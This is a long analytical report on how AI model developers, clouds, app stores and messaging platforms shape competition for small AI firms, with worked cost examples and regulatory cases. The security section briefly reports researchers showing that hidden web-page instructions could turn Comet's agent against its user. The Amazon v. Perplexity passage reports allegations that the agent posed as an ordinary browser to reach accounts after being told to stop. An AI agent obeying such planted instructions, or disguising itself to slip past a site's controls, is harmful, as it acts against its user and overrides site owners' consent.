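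The Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, was unconvinced by either side. It pointed out that cheap cloud computing had let individual investors fund start-ups at the earliest stage, so venture capitalists were investing later. First venture rounds could therefore become rarer without any fall in the number of start-ups. This objection has some support, since Ewens and colleagues also found that AWS changed what first rounds looked like.

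*Kill Zone* (2020), by Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, provides a more direct test. It examines the software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40% and the number of deals by more than 20%, both relative to software as a whole.

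They argue that customers who expect a giant to buy a new product, or to add its features, will wait instead of switching. The start-up then has fewer users and is worth less, even to the giant that buys it. A shop owner who expects her mailbox provider to add automatic replies next year might put off buying the email firm's assistant.

The main weakness is the sample, which contains only nine purchases. Large purchases also tend to happen when a field is fashionable, so funding might have fallen afterwards anyway. In a 2022 study of nearly 400 acquisitions by the five largest American technology companies, Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer found that venture funding in the affected fields rose for a while afterwards. Most of those acquisitions were much smaller than the nine. Small sales may encourage investors by showing that start-ups can find buyers, while very large ones may convince them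 that new entrants can no longer win. All of this evidence predates generative AI, and none of it measures what happens when the large technology company also supplies the start-ups.

### Coding tools and the Windsurf case

Model developers compete most openly with their own customers in programming. Companies such as Cursor and Windsurf built code editors that use Claude and other models, and paid the models' developers by the token. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which do much of the same work.

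In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had also not received direct access to Claude 4 when it launched in May. Mohan said the company had wanted to keep paying for full capacity. It had to look for capacity at other companies that host Claude, stop offering Claude to free users, and promote Google's Gemini at a discount.

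Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the cut to Windsurf's access by saying that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers. Windsurf's users could reasonably suspect another reason, since Claude Code competed with Windsurf. But Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, a much larger competitor to Claude Code, and Windsurf got Claude back soon after a different buyer took over. Both facts fit Kaplan's explanation better.

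The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, mainly because of a dispute over Microsoft's rights to the technology, according to press reports. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and some of his staff, and Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf's customers saw its main model, chief executive and owner all change within about six weeks.

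Anthropic cut off OpenAI that August, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic's terms at the time barred customers from using its service to build competing products. Read literally, the ban could cover coding editors that compete with Claude Code, although Anthropic was selling to several of them.

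Flat subscriptions may put more lasting pressure on independent coding firms than cut-offs do. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools from running on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions, so they had to use the API and pay by the token. Suppose a $200 subscription lets a heavy user consume what would cost $1,000 through the API. An independent tool would lose money serving that user for $200. But if nine users in ten consume only $50 worth, the average is $145, and an independent tool with the same mix of users could charge $200 and cover its API costs. However, heavy users have the most reason to choose whichever plan allows more usage, the model developer's or the tool's.

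The largest independents have grown quickly despite this. In the summer of 2025 Cursor replaced a fixed number of requests with a limited amount of model use, saying that newer models use more tokens on long tasks. Customers complained about unexpected bills, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds. That November it raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion and reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, about the same as Claude Code at the time. It had also released its own coding model, Composer, which reduces what it has to buy from the model developers. Cognition was valued at $10.2 billion two months after buying Windsurf.

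In a June 2026 submission to the CMA, Microsoft (2026) still listed Cursor among the substantial, growing businesses that compete with its products. Microsoft was trying to show that it faces strong competition, but Cursor's growth is hard to dispute. AI model developers had good reason to keep Cursor as a customer. Press reports in 2025 attributed more than $1 billion of Anthropic's annualised revenue to just Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

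These companies are a poor guide to what would happen to the email firm. Cursor could afford thin margins, refunds and the cost of training a model because investors gave it billions of dollars. A three-person coding start-up that lost its users to Claude Code would probably close without any press coverage, and there seems to be no good count of how many such start-ups have closed.

### What Microsoft charges rival clouds

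The best-documented case of a supplier charging its rivals more involves ordinary business software. Microsoft offers Windows Server and SQL Server on Azure and licenses both to AWS and Google, which resell them on their own clouds.

In its final decision on cloud services, the CMA found that AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more for some of this software than Microsoft's own cloud customers pay for it. A rival that matched Azure's price for those customers would lose money on the software even before paying for the machine it runs on. Pricing like this would fail the squeeze test that the hypothetical developer's $30 assistant passed.

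To see how much the licence fees matter, the CMA took each British Azure customer that spent at least $10,000 in 2024 and worked out what its Windows Server use would have cost at the prices Microsoft charges AWS. It then compared that sum with the customer's actual spending, as its *Appendix T* explains.

| Customer's yearly Azure spending | Licence cost as share of all Azure spending | Licence cost as share of spending on Windows machines |
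|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $1 million | 10–20% | 60–70% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 5–10% | 50–60% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 5–10% | 50–60% |
| $10 million to $20 million | 5–10% | 60–70% |
| Over $20 million | 5–10% | 70–80% |

Suppose Azure charges $100 for a Windows machine, and AWS would owe Microsoft $60 in licence fees to offer the same one. At the same price, AWS has $40 left to pay for the machine and make a profit. The middle column covers customers who move everything together, and the last column covers customers who are choosing where to run only their Windows machines. Most customers fall somewhere between these cases, so the CMA gave most weight to values between the two columns.

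Existing Microsoft licences give companies another reason to choose Azure. A company that already owns Windows Server licences and pays for Microsoft's upgrade plan can use them on Azure without paying for the software again. It usually can't use them on AWS or Google, although it can use its SQL Server licences there.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms were weakening AWS and Google in competition for customers who use Microsoft software. It described the two companies' profit margins on these customers as consistent with partial foreclosure. In March 2026, the CMA reported that it had seen no material progress on licensing, although Microsoft had agreed to change its egress fees.

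Microsoft disputes both the method and the conclusion. It told the CMA that the data on what customers had paid for Windows Server might be unreliable. In response, the CMA removed customers with missing figures and noted that another cloud provider had reached similar results using list prices. In its June submission, Microsoft argued that its prices reflect the different rights each licence gives, and that the fees are a very small fraction of what AWS and Google earn. It also pointed out that Google Cloud's revenue had grown 63% in a year and that Linux, a free alternative to Windows Server, runs on more than two-thirds of the processor cores that Azure customers rent.

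Microsoft and the CMA can both be right about the size of the fees, because Microsoft compares them with everything AWS and Google sell, while the CMA compares them with sales to customers who use Microsoft software. Google's growth shows that Microsoft hasn't shut it out of the cloud, but much of that growth comes from AI, so it doesn't show whether Google is winning companies that depend on Windows Server.

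Even a critic, the think tank Social Market Foundation, estimates a fairly modest cost of about £60 million a year for the British public sector, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). That is about 3% of the £1.9 billion the public sector spent on Microsoft licences in 2024–25. The email firm pays none of this because it can run on Linux and a free database.

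### Copilot and its rivals

The CMA is now examining whether Microsoft's position in office software gives its AI products a similar advantage. In October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software, which would let the CMA set rules for the company's conduct. Ingham (2026) explains in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the status means a company has "substantial and entrenched market power" and doesn't imply wrongdoing. The deadline for a final decision is February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* page (2026).

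The CMA plans to investigate whether AI companies have a "level playing field" with Copilot and whether bundling discourages customers from buying alternatives. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength partly to commercial practices and integration advantages that make things harder for other software developers.

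The anonymous provider gives the most detailed version of the complaint. Microsoft includes a basic assistant, Copilot Chat, in most of its business office subscriptions at no extra charge. Customers get used to it and then buy the paid version, which can also answer from their own emails and meetings. Microsoft also gives Copilot positions inside Word, Outlook and Teams that other companies' add-ons can't get. Some of the best ways to access a customer's work data, such as the Work IQ service, require a Copilot licence.

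If that last claim is right, a customer may have to pay for Copilot before a competing agent can work equally well. Suppose the Copilot licence costs $30 a month and the competing agent costs $25. The customer then pays $30 a month to use Copilot but $55 to use the competitor, because that requires both. The competitor therefore has to be worth at least $25 a month more to the customer than Copilot, even though its own price is lower.

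Microsoft replied in June that the full version of Copilot is an optional paid add-on that a customer's administrators control. It said outside AI companies, including Google and Anthropic, can connect to its office software through the same APIs Microsoft uses. It also argued that ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users made it hard to claim that Microsoft's power was entrenched. After the October proposal, a spokesperson repeated that all its products, "including Copilot, are open and interoperable", according to Ingham. In its formal response, Microsoft argued that the CMA shouldn't treat commercial success as evidence of entrenched power, EconoTimes reports.

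The point about the paid add-on doesn't address the complaint about the free one. The ChatGPT figure includes many people who use it at home, so it is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT can read a company's Teams meetings as well as Copilot can. The two sides contradict each other on the APIs. The anonymous provider says the ordinary connection works less well than Copilot's for Teams meetings, protected documents and files open in Office. Engineers could test this by running the same task through each connection.

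Microsoft's sales pitch gives the complaint some support. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in 2026 that Copilot was "uniquely valuable at work" because nearly every task depends on an organisation's own context, which Work IQ supplies. This gives customers a good reason to want Copilot, but it also gives Microsoft a good reason not to share the same access with competitors. The provider also competes with Microsoft and would gain if the CMA forced it to share that access.

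The email firm's risk depends on what Microsoft builds. If Outlook drafted good replies at no extra charge, customers would have much less reason to pay $50 for an assistant. The firm could still sell one that looks up the shopper's order and finds her parcel, as long as Outlook couldn't do the same.

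## Access to customers and data through platforms

To find the shopper's parcel, the email firm's assistant has to read the shop's order records, which usually sit in a store system that another company runs. The firm therefore needs permission both to reach the shop owner, for example through a mailbox connection or a place in an app store, and to access data that she keeps with another company. In each case, both the shop owner and the company that runs the platform have to agree.

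A game or a photo editor usually needs a platform's permission only to reach customers. An AI assistant is useful largely because of what it can read and do in a customer's other software, so platforms have more ways to stop it. Google, for example, restricts permission to read a user's Gmail messages. A firm that wants this permission has to pass a review, and if it stores messages on its own servers, it also needs an outside security assessment every year. The firm can't use the messages to train general-purpose AI models.

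A platform can also charge for access, slow it down, or refuse a whole category of product. Search ranking gives it a less visible form of control. Apple tells advertisers that about 65% of App Store downloads follow a search in the store, so an app that drops in the results loses customers even if it has broken no rule.

### What app stores take

Apple and Google take a commission on subscriptions and digital goods that people buy inside apps. The standard rate was 30% for years. In the US, Apple still charges that rate to developers earning more than $1 million a year, though the rate on subscriptions drops to 15% after a subscriber's first year. If the email firm sold every subscription through an app at 30%, a $15,000 commission would replace its $1,500 card fee. The firm would keep $12,500 a month instead of $26,000, and its margin would fall from 52% to 25%.

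A conventional software firm's margin would fall from 80% to 53%, a loss of about a third. The email firm would lose more than half of its margin because it also pays for the model out of the same $50. To keep $26 per user, it would have to charge $69.29.

With $600,000 a year in sales, the firm would qualify for lower rates. Apple charges small developers 15%. Google (2026) sets its service fee at 10% for a developer's first $1 million a year and for all auto-renewing subscriptions, however the customer pays. Using Google's own billing system adds 5% in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area, according to Thurrott's *Google Prepares to Drop Play Store Fees and Expand Billing Choices*. The table assumes that all 1,000 users pay the same way and that card processing costs 3% wherever the store doesn't handle the payment.

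| How users pay | Store's fee | Card fee | Left over | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the firm's website | $0 | $1,500 | $26,000 | 52% |
| In an app, 30% commission | $15,000 | $0 | $12,500 | 25% |
| In an iPhone app, small developer | $7,500 | $0 | $20,000 | 40% |
| Google Play, Google's billing | $7,500 | $0 | $20,000 | 40% |
| Google Play, firm's own billing | $5,000 | $1,500 | $21,000 | 42% |
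| US iPhone link to the website, now | $0 | $1,500 | $26,000 | 52% |
| Same link, Apple's proposed 5% | $2,500 | $1,500 | $23,500 | 47% |
| Same link, Apple's 2024 rate of 12% | $6,000 | $1,500 | $20,000 | 40% |

The firm would outgrow Apple's small-developer rate at around 2,000 users. But it may never need to pay Apple a commission, because Apple lets companies that sell directly to organisations take payment elsewhere. Commissions matter much more to AI apps for consumers, such as tutors, image generators and chat assistants. The research firm Appfigures estimated that people had spent about $3 billion in ChatGPT's mobile app by late 2025, which would have brought Apple and Google between $450 million and $900 million.

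Consumer AI apps may also benefit less from the lower rate for long-standing subscribers. RevenueCat, which manages subscriptions for tens of thousands of apps, reported in 2026 that AI apps kept about 21% of their annual subscribers after a year, compared with about 31% for other apps.

### Epic v. Apple

The three rows about US links depend on a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought in 2020. A 2021 injunction required Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying. Apple complied in January 2024 but charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a tap on the link, or 12% for small developers and second-year subscriptions, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). With a 3% card fee, developers paid 30% or 15% in total, the same as for purchases inside the app, so linking saved them nothing.

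In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in wilful contempt and barred any commission on linked purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far. It allowed Apple to recover costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support links, but Apple can collect nothing until the judge approves a rate.

On 13 August 2026, Apple proposed fees on linked purchases to the judge. It wants 15% from standard apps, 10% from subscription renewals and some partner programmes, and 5% from developers earning under $1 million a year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent for Linking Outside* (2026). Apple argued that Google charges up to 20% for linked purchases and that Epic had agreed to those rates, 9to5Mac reports. Epic says Apple's own numbers support a fee of zero.

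Even a low fee may leave developers little better off, because web checkout has its own costs, as eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases* points out. Some buyers will also give up when a link takes them out of the app. At a 5% fee, the email firm would keep $23.50 from each user who pays through the link and $20 from each who pays inside the app. If more than about 15% of buyers gave up after following the link, the firm would earn less than it would from in-app payment.

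The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June to hear Apple's appeal and has set argument for 11 January 2027. According to reports collected in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (Tsai, 2026), Apple had asked whether a court could punish it over commissions that the injunction never mentioned, and whether an order Epic had won should protect developers who never sued. The court agreed to hear only the first question. In late November, 32 states and the District of Columbia backed Epic, as did Spotify and Microsoft, according to *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026).

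A ruling will probably come by mid-2027. If Epic wins, the judge will then set a fee based on Apple's costs. If Apple wins, it must still allow links but could try to bring back the 27% and 12% commissions. A start-up that plans its prices around commission-free links is relying on an arrangement that may last less than a year.

Apple charges developers in the EU on different terms. EU law requires the company to let them point customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million for obstructing this. Apple (2026) has since announced commissions of 26% for purchases through its own payment system, 20% where the developer processes the payment, and 15% for purchases through a link. Small developers pay 15% and 10% for the first two. The developer of a large AI app who moved from Apple's payment system to a link would pay 18%, including card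 fees, instead of 26%. For a developer with the email firm's costs, this would raise the margin from 29% to 37%.

### WhatsApp and the chatbots

Until January 2026, people in Europe could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia on WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, published new terms for the API that businesses use. The terms barred companies from offering general-purpose AI assistants through the API from 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available on WhatsApp.

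The ban covered companies whose product is the assistant itself. It did not restrict a travel company's booking bot, according to PPC Land's *whatsapp bars ai chatbots as meta solidifies messaging monopoly*. It also would not restrict the email firm if the firm answered shoppers' questions on WhatsApp on behalf of the shops.

Meta said it had built the service for customer support and updates, and chatbots added a large volume of messages and needed support it wasn't set up to give. According to Pinsent Masons, a WhatsApp spokesperson called the competition claims "baseless" and said the bots strained systems not designed for them.

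Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than rival services. In November it added the new terms to the case, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them, finding that they could do serious and irreparable harm to competition, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). Meta let the assistants back in but from 16 February 2026 charged their makers about $0.069 for each reply, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*.

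In March Meta extended rival AI chatbots' paid access to WhatsApp to the rest of the European Economic Area, at €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message depending on the country, according to eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*. At ten replies a day, one user would cost the assistant's maker €14.70 to €39.69 a month, before any spending on the model. Few consumer assistants earn that much per user, and most users pay nothing.

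The European Commission decided that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order is an interim measure, which protects competition while an investigation continues, and is only the second under the current EU rules. It lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera defended the speed by arguing that the market could tip before a normal case finished. She added that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

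Meta replied that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This argument was weak when Meta introduced the fee. From November 2024 until 1 October 2026, Meta charged other businesses nothing for replies to customers, so in March 2026 it was billing AI companies for messages that it carried free for everyone else. The argument is stronger now because, since October, every business pays for replies after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number, while general-purpose assistants in the European Economic Area pay nothing.

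Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access, as MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises. The main investigation is still open.

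Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) permits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires Meta to allow them. Meta charges their makers in Brazil and, since 15 October, lets them send replies free in Türkiye. A start-up with one assistant therefore has free access to WhatsApp users in Italy, paid access in Brazil and none in Britain.

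### The cost of answering on WhatsApp

Meta now also sells businesses an AI agent that answers customers on WhatsApp, competing directly with companies like the email firm. It charges $2 per million tokens, which it estimates at four to five cents a reply, including delivery. A business that uses another company's AI pays that supplier and also pays Meta for delivery, at 0.68 cents a message in Brazil. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) compares its own agent with an outside one that looks twice as expensive, at about nine cents a reply, but also gives a figure of about two cents for a simpler outside model.

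For a Brazilian shop that needs 3,000 WhatsApp replies a month, the email firm's model would cost $45 at 1.5 cents a reply, and delivery of the 2,000 messages above the free allowance would cost $13.60. The total would be $58.60, compared with $120 to $150 for Meta's agent. But the firm's replies use only 5,500 tokens each, while Meta's estimate is based on 20,000 to 25,000. If each of the firm's replies used 24,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost 5.8 cents a reply before any discount for reused text, which is more than Meta's total charge. A rival can therefore match Meta's price on short answers but will struggle to do so on long ones unless it finds a cheaper model. Meta can also change delivery prices every quarter, with as little as one month's notice.

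### Who may read a company's records

In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns, changed its API terms to bar outside software from copying messages in bulk or using them to train large language models. It also set a much lower limit on how quickly commercial apps outside Slack's own marketplace can retrieve messages. Such an app can make one request a minute for at most 15 messages, or 21,600 messages a day.

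At that speed, an assistant would need about three months to read a company's two million past messages. A tool the company builds for itself can still fetch up to 1,000 messages at a time, at least 50 times a minute, so it would finish in about 40 minutes. The rule therefore mostly affects companies that sell search and AI tools to many employers. The Information reported that one of them, Glean, told customers the change would make it harder to use their own data with their chosen AI product. Slack gave existing installations until March 2026 to adjust.

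Slack introduced a search service that still gives outside AI some access. Approved assistants can look up messages when a user asks a question, without keeping a copy. This is enough to answer "what did we decide about the refund policy?", but it is much less useful for a product that has to build its own index of a company's chats, emails and documents to work out which are relevant.

Other vendors have taken different positions:

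| Vendor | Position on outside tools |
|---|---|
| Salesforce | The Information reported that it raised prices for software firms whose products draw on its customers' data |
| Atlassian (Jira, Confluence) | Since March 2026, an hourly allowance in which heavier requests use up more points |
| SAP | A 2026 API policy rules out outside agents that plan and carry out chains of requests, except by routes SAP endorses |
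| HubSpot | An early connection to ChatGPT, open to customers on every plan |

Vendors with the most entrenched products seem to have the tightest rules, though four vendors are too few to establish a pattern. HubSpot, which competes with the larger Salesforce, has reason to attract customers by being open. Microsoft ties some of its best access to a Copilot licence, and its position is in dispute before the CMA.

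These limits change what a small firm can sell. The email firm might want to answer questions using a shop's Slack channels as well as its order records. It could apply for Slack's marketplace and accept the storage rules, or ask each of its 1,000 shops to set up an internal app. The second route is technically easy, but the firm would probably lose most of the shops, because their owners won't register software with Slack for a $50 assistant.

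### Shopping agents and websites

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a shop and buy things for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet's agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity to stop. Amazon also said the agent put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse. Perplexity answered that an agent acting on a customer's instructions should have the same rights as the customer. It accused Amazon of wanting people to keep seeing advertisements, which an agent would ignore.

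The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and the legal question is whether the customer's permission is enough without Amazon's. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the law when it kept using Facebook accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and she ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of the site. The appeals court suspended that order later the same month while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

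If Amazon's view prevails, almost any site with a login could refuse agents by sending a letter. The email firm's assistant would need consent from every store system and delivery company it logs in to, even when the shop owner gives it her password. But the same appeals court held in 2022, in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that collecting data from pages anyone can see probably doesn't break this law.

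Amazon also runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which purchases goods from other retailers' websites for shoppers. In January 2026, several small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon said that retailers could opt out, which is a weaker form of consent than it demands from Perplexity, which has to stay out until Amazon agrees. In early 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to bar AI agents that buy without human review, unless eBay has given permission.

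Websites have begun to charge AI crawlers for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare started blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites that use its network, and began testing a system that lets site owners set a price for each crawler visit. Cloudflare argued that AI companies take pages but send back few readers. By its count, in June 2025 Anthropic crawled about 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI about 1,700, and Google about 14.

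Small charges for data add up for a business that needs it often. Suppose 30% of the email firm's million monthly emails are about a parcel, and a delivery company charges one cent each time the assistant checks its tracking page. That would cost $3,000 a month and cut the firm's margin from 52% to 46%. The delivery company might well prefer to provide the data free, because shoppers who get an answer don't phone the company.

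### Security, cost and consent

Each of these restrictions has a plausible reason, and the security reason is often strong. In August 2025, hackers stole access keys belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool that many companies had connected to Salesforce, and used them to copy records from more than 700 organisations. Those companies had agreed to the connection, but their consent did not protect them. In the same month, researchers at the browser company Brave showed that instructions hidden on a web page could make Comet's agent act against its user.

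One party's consent can also expose other people's data. An employer that connects an AI tool to Slack agrees on behalf of its staff and exposes messages from people at other companies who share its channels. The shopper who asked about her parcel did not agree to anything the email firm does.

Cost is the easiest of the three reasons to test, because a platform that objects to the load can charge for it. Meta's March fee doesn't fit this explanation unless a chatbot's reply cost far more to carry than a shop's, and Ribera said that Meta had given no convincing justification. Atlassian's allowance fits better, because requests that do more work use up more of it.

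A fair test of whether a restriction protects users or the platform's own assistant is whether an outside product could gain access by meeting the same standard. Google's review of Gmail apps passes, though at some expense to small firms. Slack's marketplace partly passes, although its owner, Salesforce, sells AI agents that compete with the tools it limits. Meta's rule fails because no amount of security or payment gets an outside assistant onto WhatsApp in a country whose law doesn't require it. Amazon is harder to judge. Agents that identified themselves would remove one of its main complaints, but nothing would oblige Amazon to admit them.

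In July 2026 the European Commission set binding measures meant to let rival AI assistants compete on equal terms on Android phones, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

### What sellers earn through platforms

Platforms also bring small firms customers they couldn't find alone. An Apple-funded study by the consultancy Analysis Group found that small US developers' App Store earnings rose 76% between 2021 and 2024. It also found that Apple took no commission on more than 90% of the sales that apps made possible, mostly because those sales were of physical goods, travel and advertising. AI subscriptions are among the remaining sales, on which Apple does take a commission.

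Most apps earn very little. RevenueCat found in 2024 that only about 17% of new subscription apps reached $1,000 a month in revenue. The figure covers apps of all kinds, and including those that never earned enough to need subscription software would lower it. Getting an app into a store is easy, and the store's commission is a minor problem if few people find the app. Getting noticed is harder, and the growth in AI-written apps since 2025 has probably made it more so.

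Cloud marketplaces charge far less. AWS takes 3% of most software subscriptions sold through its marketplace and as little as 1.5% of the largest private deals. The email firm would pay 3% of $50,000, or $1,500, which is the same as its card fee, so its margin would stay at 52%. AWS can afford a low fee because it also earns from hosting, and it has a reason to keep the fee low because sellers could deal with business buyers directly. Customers like the marketplace because some of what they buy there counts towards the spending they have promised AWS. Since May 2025, only products that run entirely on AWS count, so sellers that want those customers have a new reason to stay on AWS.

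The research firm Canalys estimated sales through the big cloud marketplaces at $16 billion in 2023 and forecast $85 billion for 2028. Large vendors appear to get much of these sales. The security company CrowdStrike has sold more than $1 billion in a year through AWS's marketplace. A small AI firm that sells to banks might close a deal months sooner through that marketplace, because the bank has already approved AWS as a supplier. A firm that sells $50 assistants to shop owners doesn't get this advantage, because shop owners don't buy them through cloud marketplaces.

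The stores inside AI assistants are newer and have fewer visible results so far. OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, when users had already made three million customised versions of ChatGPT, and promised to pay American makers based on how much their versions were used. It tested the payments with a small group, and there seem to be no public figures on what they earned. In December 2025 it opened a directory of apps that run inside ChatGPT. Its rules at the time let developers sell physical goods there but not subscriptions or other digital products. The email firm could have used the directory to serve existing customers and to reach new ones, who would have had to sign up on its website. Anthropic opened a marketplace for business software in March 2026 and took no commission at launch, but began with a handful of established companies.

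Whether a listing is profitable depends on how many of its buyers are new. If the email firm adds an iPhone app with in-app payment at a 15% commission, it keeps $20 a month from each user who pays through the app, compared with $26 from each existing customer. It therefore loses $6 a month on every existing customer who switches, and breaks even if the app attracts three new users for every ten who switch. At 30%, it keeps $12.50 from each app user and loses $13.50 on each switch, so it needs eleven new users for every ten who switch to avoid a loss.

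## What regulators and firms do to reduce dependence

The email firm can avoid an app store's commission by selling on its own website, but it has no similar way to avoid a cloud provider's terms for customers who leave. Regulators in Europe and Britain have begun to change those terms. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission brought AWS and Azure under the EU's strictest rules for technology companies.

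The firm's hypothetical move to a cheaper host gives a rough way to judge such measures. Regulators have so far concentrated on egress fees, which make up only $5,000 of the move's $45,000 cost. More than half of the cost is engineering work.

### How the EU made AWS and Azure gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts extra duties on gatekeepers, companies whose services other businesses need to reach users. It sets three requirements for being a gatekeeper and presumes that a company meets them once it passes certain thresholds.

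| Requirement | What triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years, or an average market value of €75 billion, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

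Amazon and Microsoft are far above the financial thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), but their clouds fall short of the user threshold. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers sell mostly through company contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. For example, a shopper's message about her parcel passes through a rented server, but she has no account with the server's owner and pays it nothing. The law counts people who pay to use a cloud service, so it probably excludes her.

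The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds as a gatekeeper, after a market investigation that weighs factors such as size, lock-in, switching costs and vertical integration. The main difference is that the Commission must show that such a company is a gatekeeper, whereas a company above the thresholds must show that it isn't.

The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure, under the Digital Markets Act after investigations it opened in November 2025 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). It found that they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and are gateways for businesses in fields such as travel, healthcare and finance that offer digital services to consumers. It also found that their size and range create strong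 dependence, and that their proprietary features make it hard to leave. Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until June 2027, to comply. The Commission can fine either company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't.

In June the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) also cited AI as a reason, calling AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and saying that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand. The two companies' combined worldwide share fell from 49% to 45% in a year, which doesn't fit the claim about new demand very well. But Europe may differ, and a provider can lose share while its existing customers stay locked in, so the figures weaken the argument about AI more than the argument about lock-in.

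### Objections to the designation

Amazon will challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google Cloud's growing power, according to Foo (2026), *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Google now has 16% of the world market to Microsoft's 19%, which gives the complaint some force. The gap was much wider in the CMA's figures for 2024, which put Google at 5% to 10% of infrastructure services and Microsoft at 30% to 40%. Some of Microsoft's fiercest critics, including the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also want the Commission to look at Google (Open Markets Institute Europe, *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*).

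The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to applying the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) to cloud services, arguing that businesses buy them for their own operations and don't rely on them to reach European consumers. It would prefer ordinary EU competition law, which requires evidence of harm in each case. The Chamber has a point about the kind of dependence involved. WhatsApp decides whether a chatbot can talk to its users, but the email firm's cloud host doesn't control which shops find the firm. The firm depends on its host because leaving is expensive. But the claim that cloud lies outside the DMA's original aims is hard to accept, because lawmakers included cloud computing in its list of covered services in 2022.

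The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre that is generally sceptical of such regulation, worries that "gatekeeper" will come to mean only that a firm is big. It also argues that the Commission can't simply predict that AI will entrench AWS and Azure, because the EU's General Court has required specific reasoning for such forecasts. Amazon's appeal will probably test this argument. A gatekeeper's duties continue during an appeal unless the court agrees to suspend them, and in 2024 the court refused to do so for TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

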